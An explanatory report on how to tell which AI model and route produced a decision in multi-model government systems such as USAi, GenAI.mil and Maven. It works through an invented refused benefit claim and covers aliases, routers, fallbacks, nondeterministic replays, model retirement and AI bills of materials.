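# Attributing decisions to specific models in multi-model government AI systems

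## What does it mean to ask which model made a government decision?

Government offices increasingly use AI systems that combine several models, often from several companies, with software choosing among them for each request. A *multi-model system* is any AI system in which two or more models can contribute to an output. When a decision made using such a system turns out to be wrong, a court, an auditor or the system's developer may want to know which model produced the faulty part. Attribution means identifying that model and its version, how the request reached it, and how much its output influenced the office's decision.

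A model produces an output, such as text, a score or a list, while a decision is the act of a public body, usually with an official's name under it. Pentagon officials, for instance, have talked openly about using an in-house AI platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). A model may write every sentence of such a report, but the department still sends it and vouches for it. Asking which model made a decision is therefore slightly odd even when there is only one model, and odder when there are several and a person at the end of the process.

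### The parts of a multi-model system

In this report, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set by training. Companies keep retraining and adjusting their models, so one model name usually covers several sets of weights over time. A *snapshot* is one version with fixed weights. Identifying exactly which model gave an answer therefore requires identifying the snapshot.

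Software often requests a model by name, rather than by specific snapshot, through an API (application programming interface, the agreed format in which one program requests work from another). That name may be an *alias*, which the supplier can point to a new snapshot without the customer changing anything. For example, a supplier might sell a model under the name "drafter-large", which leads to a January snapshot in March and a newer one in April, while the customer's software stays identical. Customers like aliases because they get improvements without changing their software, but aliases are also one reason why rerunning an old request can give a different answer.

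A *router* is software that decides which model handles a request. It is usually used to save money and time. Small models are cheap and fast, but large ones handle difficult material better, so the router estimates which kind a request needs. A *fallback* is a second model or supplier that takes over when the first fails, is overloaded or refuses. Users may not notice either one because they see only the answer.

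The *route* is the full path of one request. It consists of the router's choice, the snapshot, the supplier, the settings, any fallback and any tools the model used, such as a database search. Settings include the office's standing instructions to the model and the amount of randomness in its answers. They are part of the route because the same snapshot can write a different letter under different instructions.

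### USAi, GenAI.mil and Maven

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buying and shared services for much of the US federal government, opened a platform called USAi in August 2025. GSA's chief information officer, Dave Shive, called it a "model garden", a portfolio staff could choose from because models have different strengths. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, the first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. GSA ran three evaluations on each model before listing it: one for safety (such as whether it produced hate speech), one for how well it answered questions, and one in which testers tried to break it.

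USAi now consists of a chat assistant, an API and a console where managers can track usage and compare models. The API connects to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; GSA no longer names Meta among these companies. Agencies pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, and a GSA official has described a shift from small pilots to "operational use", as Bracken reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026).

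GSA built the USAi API on OpenAI's request format, giving agencies one point of access to many suppliers' models, which they can choose by capability, cost and speed. Because every model accepts the same kind of request, an agency may be able to switch suppliers by changing only the model name. This makes it much easier to avoid depending on a single vendor, but it also means the agency's own code may hold almost no record of whose model did the work. A router then automates the choice of model, which it makes thousands of times a day.

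After testing a model on USAi, an agency can also buy it through the ordinary federal marketplace. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, described a 40% discount for federal agencies on usage of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. Two agencies that both report using Claude may therefore be using it under different contracts and with different settings, and GSA's evaluations may not cover either agency's configuration.

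GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude but never did. More than three million people can use the platform, and almost 1.7 million had done so by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). One official complained in September that it had no API, which suggests that for now people mostly pick a model themselves in a chat window, rather than having agency software pick it.

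The names on GenAI.mil refer to products, and a company can change the model inside a product without changing the product's name. "ChatGPT Mil," for example, is the product that OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presented as a custom ChatGPT. Civilian agencies also got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through a product, ChatGPT Enterprise, in August 2026, as Kelley reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). An official who writes "drafted with ChatGPT" in a file has recorded the product but not the model.

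The third system, the Maven Smart System, is much less like a chat window. Palantir, a software company, built it for the US military, which uses it to analyse classified data and to find and rank targets, according to Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post. Claude was part of Maven until the Pentagon removed it in 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, because the leading company changes monthly, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list in October: xAI, OpenAI, Google, and open-weight models (ones whose weights anybody can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said application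 developers choose among them. His list, reported in Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026), covers the whole department, so it is safer to say only that Maven itself has offered ChatGPT and Grok.

"Maven produced this" thus does not identify the model, much like "drafted with ChatGPT". Which model was used depends on the month and may also have depended on the branch of the military. In March 2026, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that his service would not use Claude within Maven, while Capital Brief described Claude as still in use there in the campaign in Iran.

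### A refused benefit claim

Targeting systems are secret and chat platforms are loose, so an invented case of a more ordinary kind will serve better for working through the details. A public benefits office pays a housing allowance to people who earn less than 2,000 a month. It decides claims with the help of a multi-model system that a contractor put together from these parts:

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it |
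|---|---|---|
| Reader model | Extracts facts from the claimant's documents into a fact sheet | An open-weight model on the office's own servers |
| Router | Sends each claim to the small or the large drafting model | The contractor |
| Small and large drafting models | Write the decision letter from the fact sheet | Supplier A, which the system calls by alias |
| Fallback drafting model | Writes the letter when Supplier A's models fail, are overloaded or refuse | Supplier B |
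| Checker model | Compares the letter with the fact sheet and flags errors | Supplier C |
| Caseworker | Reads the letter, changes it if necessary, and signs | The office |

In early March 2026 a woman applies and sends in her February payslip, which shows pay of 1,640 for the month and 3,280 for the year so far. She qualifies, but on 10 March the office refuses her in a letter that lists her monthly income as 3,280. The checker flags nothing and a caseworker signs. She appeals on 10 November.

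By then the office has her application, the payslip, the signed letter and one line of technical information, the model name "drafter-large". The contractor's software fills in that line when it sends a request, before the router chooses a model. The office deleted the fact sheet after 90 days, as it does with all working files. Supplier A had an outage for part of 10 March, so Supplier B's model may have written the letter.

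The system treated a yearly total as a monthly wage, but it's hard to tell where the error happened because two different failures would produce the same letter. The reader model may have put 3,280 on the fact sheet as monthly pay, in which case every later part worked correctly from a false fact. Or it may have copied both figures with the right labels, in which case the drafting model used the wrong one and the checker missed it.

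### Four questions in one

At an appeal, someone will ask which model decided the claim. This combines four questions, about identity, route, cause and responsibility, and answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

Identity concerns which artifact ran. A full answer names the snapshot of each model that took part, including the specific versions of the reader and Supplier A's large drafting model. "Drafter-large" is not a full answer because it is an alias and because the software recorded it before any model had responded.

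The route is how the request reached the model, including whether the router classed the claim as simple, whether the outage pushed it to Supplier B, and which standing instructions the office had in force that day. An investigator can know the snapshot and still miss a fault in the route. For example, the defect may be a router that sends complicated payslips to the small model, even though that model performs as well as its supplier promised. An investigator can also have a perfect record that the request went to Supplier A's large model but no way to tell which snapshot the alias pointed to.

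Cause is the question of how much each part contributed to the refusal. The natural test is whether the office would still have refused her if that part had worked properly and everything else had stayed the same. If the reader model made the mistake, a different drafting model would probably have refused her too, so identifying the drafting model means investigating a part that did nothing wrong. If the drafting model made the mistake, a working checker would have stopped the letter, and so would a caseworker who looked at the payslip. Because fixing any one of several parts could have prevented the refusal, there may be no single model that decided.

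Law, contracts and official duties determine who is responsible for the refusal. Engineering can only inform the answer. The *provider* is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it under its own authority. Here, the office is the deployer. It refused the claim in its own name, and it can plausibly owe the claimant a remedy even if nobody learns which model wrote the letter. Even if everyone knew the snapshot, the route and the faulty step, the office, the contractor and the suppliers could still argue about who pays.

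The claimant needs none of this to get the refusal overturned, since the appeal body can check her payslip against the 2,000 limit and reverse the decision in an afternoon. But if she claims compensation for eight months of unpaid rent, or the office tries to recover its costs from a supplier, a court may have to decide cause and responsibility. It then needs evidence about that particular letter on the day in question, and the other side must be able to examine and contest that evidence.

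An auditor cares more about similar letters than about that one. The auditor needs to know how many claimants sent in payslips with a yearly total, and how many of those claims took the same route between the first faulty letter and the last. This requires identifying the model and route for every claim the office decided, though some identifications can be uncertain. If the records identify both for 950 of 1,000 letters, the auditor can estimate the size of the problem and ask the office to review the remaining 50 by hand. The auditor can't do either if each file contains only a single alias.

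Developers at the contractor or a supplier want to reproduce the mistake and stop it from recurring. They need the snapshot, the settings and the exact input to find which part failed, because the repair depends on it. A misreading calls for a better reader model, while a drafting error might need only a clearer instruction. Developers can also work from a guess, since guesses are quick to test. A developer who suspects the reader model can feed it 200 payslips with yearly totals and count the errors. If it confuses the two figures in 30 of them, the developer has found something worth fixing. The court would then know that the reader model is prone to this mistake, but not whether the model made it on 10 March.

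## Why does a model's name not identify what answered?

Even if the contractor changed its software to record the model name given in each reply, instead of filling in "drafter-large" beforehand, two letters with the same name on file could have come from different weights, or from the same weights running under conditions that change the text. Suppliers describe most of these possibilities in their documentation.

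### Aliases and product names

OpenAI's API offers chat-latest, an alias for the model that ChatGPT's paying users currently get. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company put a new snapshot behind that name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. An office that called chat-latest from the start of June to the end of November would have used five snapshots, though OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

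A model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one snapshot whose weights never change. Anthropic changed its naming convention between the two, so an auditor has to know which convention applied. Even a snapshot's release date doesn't establish when the alias began pointing to it. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* says that in 2025 the company typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so for several days either the old or the new snapshot might have answered.

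Names in chat products are even less precise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who selects "GPT-6" gets GPT-6 Sol at most thinking levels but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Two names can also refer to much the same thing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities, but only Fable has safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and can decline them.

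### How a router chooses

A simple router follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as sending every claim with more than three documents to the large model. A learned router uses the text of a new request to predict how well each candidate model would answer it, then weighs that prediction against each candidate's price. To build one, developers collect past requests, have each candidate answer them, and have people or another model grade the answers. They then train a small model on the graded answers to make the predictions.

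Suppose the contractor's router predicts the chance that each drafting model will write an acceptable letter, then subtracts 0.025 for every cent the letter costs. The small model costs 0.2 cents a letter and the large one 2.2 cents, so they lose 0.005 and 0.055. The large model therefore gets a claim only if the router expects it to do better by more than 0.05. That is the threshold. Now take two fact sheets with identical facts and slightly different wording:

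| Line in the fact sheet | Small model's score | Large model's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No other income" | 0.92 − 0.005 = 0.915 | 0.96 − 0.055 = 0.905 | Small |
| "Other income: nil" | 0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895 | 0.96 − 0.055 = 0.905 | Large |

The router treats the two lines differently even though they mean the same thing. Perhaps "nil" appeared mostly in the accounts of self-employed people in its training data, and the small model handled those badly. Since the reader model writes the fact sheet, a trivial change in its wording can decide which drafting model writes the letter. The contractor can also move the threshold. If it lowers the charge from 0.025 to 0.015 per cent of cost, the threshold falls to 0.03 and both fact sheets go to the large model.

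*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveyed eight platforms and found that none gave customers a full record of how their requests were routed. It also summarised the documentation for two commercial routers. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that sells many companies' models, predicts how well each model in a family would respond and returns the name of the one it chose. Microsoft's router has modes called Balanced, Cost and Quality, so an administrator can redirect thousands of requests by changing one setting.

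A router's decision to send a claim to the small model is only weak evidence that the claim was simple. Schmalbach also cited LLMRouterBench, a 2026 benchmark on which several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### Fallbacks and safety rules

Suppliers differ in what triggers a fallback. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, can switch to another model when the first is down, has hit a usage limit or refuses on content grounds, according to Schmalbach. It returns the name of the model that answered.

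Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a much narrower form of fallback. Its API retries a request on another model only when a safety classifier declines the request and the customer has turned this feature on. During an outage or an overload, the customer gets an error. If Supplier A works the same way, only the contractor's own software could have sent the claim to Supplier B on 10 March. Supplier A might have only a record of a failed request, so the evidence would have to come from the contractor or Supplier B.

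Anthropic's API responses name the model that answered, but software can easily read the name from the wrong place. After one refusal, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that shows a handoff, because no model declined those requests. Two models can also produce one answer. If a classifier stops a model halfway through streaming an answer (sending it piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the text already written. The stream opens with the first model's name, so software that reads only the opening would attribute the whole answer to that model.

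The same program can behave differently on another cloud. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each answer. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect supports this kind of fallback only on Anthropic's own API. It ignores the setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a request refused there does not go to a fallback model.

By default, Anthropic's apps can switch models during a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. For example, requests about hacking can move from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. The app labels the answer and then stays on the older model until the user switches back. But a caseworker who copies the answer into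 a letter will probably leave out the label.

OpenAI has routed for safety as well. In September 2025 Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which sensitive or emotional messages could go to a different model, one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A hardship claim seems like the sort of text that might trigger this rerouting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* still warns that older models may route requests for safety. Files from mid-2026 are harder to attribute still, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described how the Instant option could pass a hard question to the slower Thinking model without always showing it.

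### When the weights stay the same

Suppliers also change the software around a model. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a fixed name, but it can change its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software. It tells customers that such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving oddly. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights.

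Some of these updates affected how a model reads documents but didn't change its name. On 13 March OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. If the office had used GPT-5.4 to read payslips, a scan from 10 March would probably have gone through the faulty version, and a rerun in November would not. In September OpenAI fixed a similar bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three days after releasing them, and advised customers who use images to repeat their evaluations.

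A customer's settings can also change the answer. Reasoning effort controls how much working a model does before it answers. OpenAI set the default to medium for GPT-5.5, so an office that left the setting blank would have used medium effort and might have no record of it. Service tier is the processing speed a customer pays for. Schmalbach noted that OpenAI could downgrade priority requests to standard when a customer's traffic rose too quickly, and that the response showed which tier was used. Since July, requests labelled "priority" have gone to a newer service called Fast mode. Tiers mainly affect speed and price, so a change of tier is one of the less likely explanations for a wrong letter.

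An open-weight model can also change while keeping its name, because whoever runs it can compress it. *Quantising* a model means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.137 and 0.062 both become 0.1. Each rounding error is tiny, but across billions of weights these errors can change an answer. The office's technicians might have swapped the reader model for a 4-bit copy in February to free up memory, and seen no reason to rename it.

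A dozen companies may sell the same open-weight model under one name. OpenRouter favours the cheapest host by default and takes recent outages into account, so two requests a minute apart can go to different companies. Those companies may use different chips, software and levels of compression. The model's name doesn't reveal these differences, though statistical tests on the outputs can detect some of them.

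Finally, a model's input includes more than the claim. Every request carries a system prompt with the office's standing instructions, and the software may add documents from a database. If somebody shortened "state the claimant's monthly income" to "state the claimant's income" on 9 March, the yearly total could have ended up in the letter the next day even though no model had changed. New guidance in the database could have a similar effect, as could a web search, which OpenAI's models can choose to run once a customer has enabled it. Old instructions can also be hard to recover. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for that feature. An office that kept its only copy there would have needed to save it elsewhere before then.

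### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The obvious way to investigate the refusal is a *replay*, sending the recorded request again under the recorded conditions. This may not produce the same letter, even with the right snapshot and instructions.

One reason is sampling. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that when the drafting model reached the income line, it gave the correct figure, 1,640, a 97% chance and 3,280 a 3% chance. Twenty replays would then all be correct 54% of the time (0.97 multiplied by itself twenty times). A run of correct letters is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't make the original error, while a wrong letter shows only that the model is prone to it.

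Investigators could once remove most of this randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token, but some of the newest models don't allow this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return its token probabilities, which would have shown how close the model came to writing something else. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*.

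Some services accept a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when customers reuse the same seed and settings, and Microsoft's *Reproducible output* also describes reproducibility as best effort, not guaranteed. Both companies return a code called a system fingerprint, which represents the configuration on their side. If the fingerprint has changed, an investigator knows that the conditions of the original request no longer hold, but not what is different.

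Even at temperature zero, a model's answers vary because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model does billions of such sums for each token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently is that servers process several customers' requests together in batches of varying size. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's many processors finish. The size of a batch affects how the software divides up the sums, which changes how the results are rounded. The same batch gives the same result every time, but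 its size depends on how many other people are using the server, which no customer can see or control. The rounding usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may then change.

Thinking Machines asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

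The Feynman answers diverged at a harmless choice of words. Rounding could turn 1,640 into 3,280 only if the model was close to undecided between them, which is unlikely if it had read a correctly labelled fact sheet. Rounding is therefore a good explanation when a replay differs from the original only in phrasing, but if the replay reverses the decision, an investigator should first check whether the route changed or the model was very unsure.

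Serving a model this way takes more computing time. In Thinking Machines' test, a smaller model on one chip produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The researchers had made little effort to optimise it. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (March 2026), from a company that sells AI code editing, put the overhead at about 34%. The overhead has probably fallen, but these figures are a poor guide to what it would be for a large supplier. The supplier would also have to serve every request deterministically, because a deterministic replay might not reproduce a letter that an ordinary server wrote. The office could do this for the reader model, which it runs itself, but Supplier A would have to agree to do it for the drafting models.

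### Retired models

The snapshot may be gone by the time of an appeal. Suppliers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones, because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, as Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explained. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, and it may retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons.

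The refused claimant appealed eight months after the decision. If the office had used one of the following models on 10 March, this is how long it would have had to run a replay:

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Time left on 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | None |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 snapshot) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | None |
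| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 20 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025 snapshot) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |

These dates apply to the suppliers' own services. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they sell, so a snapshot that is no longer on Anthropic's API may still be available for a while on another cloud. It's worth checking those clouds before giving up on a replay, though the surrounding software may differ there.

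Retired models are not always deleted. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make old models available again. A replay may therefore be possible, but Anthropic has not promised to run one for a customer, an auditor or a court. The replay would also be only approximate unless Anthropic restored the serving software of the time. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. This would help an office that expects a dispute more than one that hears of it eight months later.

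The reader model is the easiest part to preserve, since the office can copy its weights, software and settings and keep them for as long as appeals are possible. The office still has the payslip, so it can run the reader on it again. Replaying the drafting step is harder, even if Supplier A still offers the right snapshot, because the office deleted the fact sheet in June. A new fact sheet might be worded differently, and the router might then send it to a different model.

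## Can a bill of materials show which model was used?

The office has to know what was in its March system before it can rerun or examine it in November. The software industry already lists this kind of information in a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An *SBOM for AI* also covers models, datasets and other AI components. An SBOM can show which models could have written the refusal letter, but not which one did. Combining it with other records can rule some of them out.

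### What SBOMs are for

Most software is built largely from other people's software. The contractor's system probably uses a free library to open PDF files, and that library relies on others to handle images and fonts. If somebody finds a security hole in the font library, the office needs to know whether its system includes that library. The contractor may not know, because it didn't choose the font library. With SBOMs, the office's security staff can search the list for every system they run for the library's name and version.

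The current baseline is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner organisations from the US and 13 other countries. It replaces a US list from 2021 and creates no legal duties.

It has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, relationship to other components, hash value and hash algorithm. A *hash* is a short code that a standard formula, the algorithm, computes from a file. Changing any part of the file gives a different code, so two people who compute the same hash can be confident they have the same file.

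CISA also says an SBOM should list every component, including the components of components, and that each new version of the software should come with a new SBOM. Where a value is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. The aim is to let someone who hears of a flaw in a library conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them if the library isn't listed.

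The same reasoning works for models. If Supplier A announces that one of its snapshots misread tables for a week, an office whose SBOMs were complete and never listed that snapshot can conclude that it was not affected. A full set of SBOMs would also have helped the Pentagon find Claude in its systems when it set out to remove the model in 2026.

Other parts of the baseline suit models less well. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, although it can include configuration files that matter for security. The office's standing instructions to the drafting model are plain text, so a contractor could plausibly omit them, and the SBOM would then not record a rewording on 9 March.

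CISA also replaced the 2021 field for a component's supplier with one for its producer, because people disagreed about whether a distributor counted as the supplier. That makes sense for a library, since every distributor should pass on the same file. But companies that sell the same open-weight model may run it differently, and the producer field would name the model's developer whichever company ran it.

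CISA acknowledges that AI systems and online services may need more fields, but adds none for them. It also warns that online services change so often that issuing a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both suppliers and customers.

### What the G7 added for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had already published a list for AI in May 2026, called *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Seven national agencies, including CISA, issued it in collaboration with the European Commission. It supplements the ordinary SBOM fields, with some overlap, and has 50 elements in seven groups called clusters:

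| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system as a whole, including its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, licence and limitations |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The content and origin of the data behind the models |
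| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Seven of the 13 model elements help identify a model: its name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash value and hash algorithm. The identifier is a code that software can look up in a database. The version is whatever label the producer uses to mark a change, and the timestamp can be the date of either the latest update or the official release. A model can have several producers, for instance if one company trained it and another trained it further. CISA's general rules allow only one producer for each component.

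The hash element can come from files other than the model's weights. The working group's example is a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". A hash of the weights identifies a snapshot exactly, but a hash of a settings file could stay the same while the weights changed. An auditor therefore has to ask which file the hash came from.

The list has little on systems that call a model over the internet. One element, "system data flow", describes how data moves between parts of the system, and the list gives the APIs of external services as one example of what to include there. The contractor could use this element to explain that claims go from the reader model to the router, and then to Supplier A or Supplier B. But no element specifically covers the router's rules, the order of fallbacks or whether a model's name is an alias. The working group considered an element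 for how much an AI system decides on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently.

The whole list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in its summary, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), that such guidance often ends up in contracts and procurement rules. It suggested that buyers with higher-risk uses consider requiring suppliers to update their SBOMs whenever a model changes.

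In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew memoranda that had directed US agencies to obtain security attestations and, where appropriate, software bills of materials (SBOMs) from software suppliers. Agencies now decide what to ask for according to risk. Medical devices are an exception. Morgan Lewis noted that federal law requires an SBOM when a company seeks approval for what the law calls a "cyber device". A benefits office would probably have to ask for an SBOM in its contract.

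### How the two main formats identify a model

CISA names two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange). CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. CycloneDX supporters call an SBOM for models in this format a machine-learning bill of materials. CycloneDX version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *Standard ECMA-424*, 2025). SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, and its version 3.0 introduced an AI profile, a set of fields for AI systems and models.

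Both formats produce text files that software can read. In CycloneDX, a very short entry for the large drafting model might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "Supplier A",
  "name": "drafter-large",
  "version": "unknown"
}
```

The fields that matter for identity line up roughly as follows:

| Question | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 AI profile |
|---|---|---|
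| Is this component a model? | `type` is "machine-learning-model" | An `AIPackage` whose purpose is "model" |
| What is its name? | `name` | `name` |
| Which version is it? | `version`, optional | `packageVersion`, required |
| Which company is behind it? | `publisher`, optional | `suppliedBy`, required |
| Where can someone get the file? | `externalReferences`, optional | `downloadLocation`, required |
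| Which exact file is it? | `hashes`, optional | `verifiedUsing`, optional |
| Which model does it derive from? | `pedigree`, optional | A relationship to another package |
| Which online services does the system use? | A separate list of services | A services profile, in draft for version 3.1 |

SPDX is the stricter of the two. According to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a technical summary of the format, it also requires a release time. The required fields work well for the reader model, which anybody can download. But a closed model has no download location, so the contractor would have to fill that required field with a placeholder or the address of a web page. The profile's own conformance rules, in SPDX's *AI*, instead require each AI package to have exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence (the licence that the SBOM's author believes applies).

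Either format can record that the office's 4-bit reader is a compressed copy of another model. In CycloneDX, the contractor would list the original model as an "ancestor". CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* does this for a fictional speech model, listing the model it was derived from.

Neither format prevents the contractor from entering an alias. The version can be any text, so "drafter-large" with the version "latest" is valid in both. CycloneDX's own example gives a dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT", which Java programmers use for a development build that may still change, nearly the opposite of the word's meaning in this report. Checking that an SBOM is valid therefore doesn't show an auditor whether its version labels are fixed.

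CycloneDX can already list online services alongside components, and SPDX is adding something similar. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) described traditional package-based SBOMs as insufficient for cloud systems. Version 3.1 adds a services profile, which SPDX says can identify "4th party" dependencies, meaning the companies a supplier relies on. The contractor could use this profile to record whose cloud Supplier A's models run on. The first release candidate came out in January 2026, but SPDX's *News & Announcements* listed no final version by September.

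### How complete real SBOMs for AI are

Researchers often call an SBOM for AI an AIBOM, short for AI bill of materials. The largest study of AIBOMs is probably *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). It covered 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The study used an OWASP tool to build a CycloneDX file from the information on each model's page. The tool also scores each file out of 100 by how many of the expected fields have a value.

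The average score was 54 out of 100 and the best was 68.7. Every file had a name, a version and an identifier. Most of the gaps were in the documentation of how a model works and what its limits are, which is worth 30 points and was about 20% complete on average. Only 39% of the files listed any training or reference datasets.

The perfect result for versions means only that every version field had a value. Erfan and colleagues didn't check whether that value was correct or distinguished one set of weights from another. Nearly every file also had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.2%, contained more than placeholder text. The study covered models on a public site, so its results don't extend to closed models that customers use through an API.

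The low overall score may be partly due to the tool. Seven fields about the models, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 files. It seems more likely that the tool failed to extract this information than that no developer had ever described an intended use. *ES-Trace* (2026) also criticizes such studies for relying on completeness measures from the tools themselves, which mostly read a model's description page without checking linked documents for the missing details. The score of 54 therefore probably understates what developers disclosed, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

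The formats seem able to hold what organisations need. In 2024 a large multinational software company compared one proposed standard with the checklist its developers already had to complete under its ethics policy. The standard had fields for everything on the checklist, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). Getting people to fill in the fields is harder. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributed low adoption to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping the lists up to date. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reported that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains in July 2025 also complained that everybody was making SBOMs for AI differently. The G7 list, published ten months after that meeting, may help.

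### An SBOM for the benefits system

Suppose the contractor had produced an SBOM for AI on 2 March 2026, eight days before the refusal. Without the ordinary libraries and the datasets, it might look like this:

| Model | Producer | Version | Hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader model, 4-bit copy | Developer of the open-weight model | 2.1 | 9f3c…07e1 |
| Router's prediction model | The contractor | 1.8 | 47ab…c290 |
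| drafter-small | Supplier A | Unknown (alias) | Unknown |
| drafter-large | Supplier A | Unknown (alias) | Unknown |
| Fallback drafting model | Supplier B | Snapshot of 12 January 2026 | Unknown |
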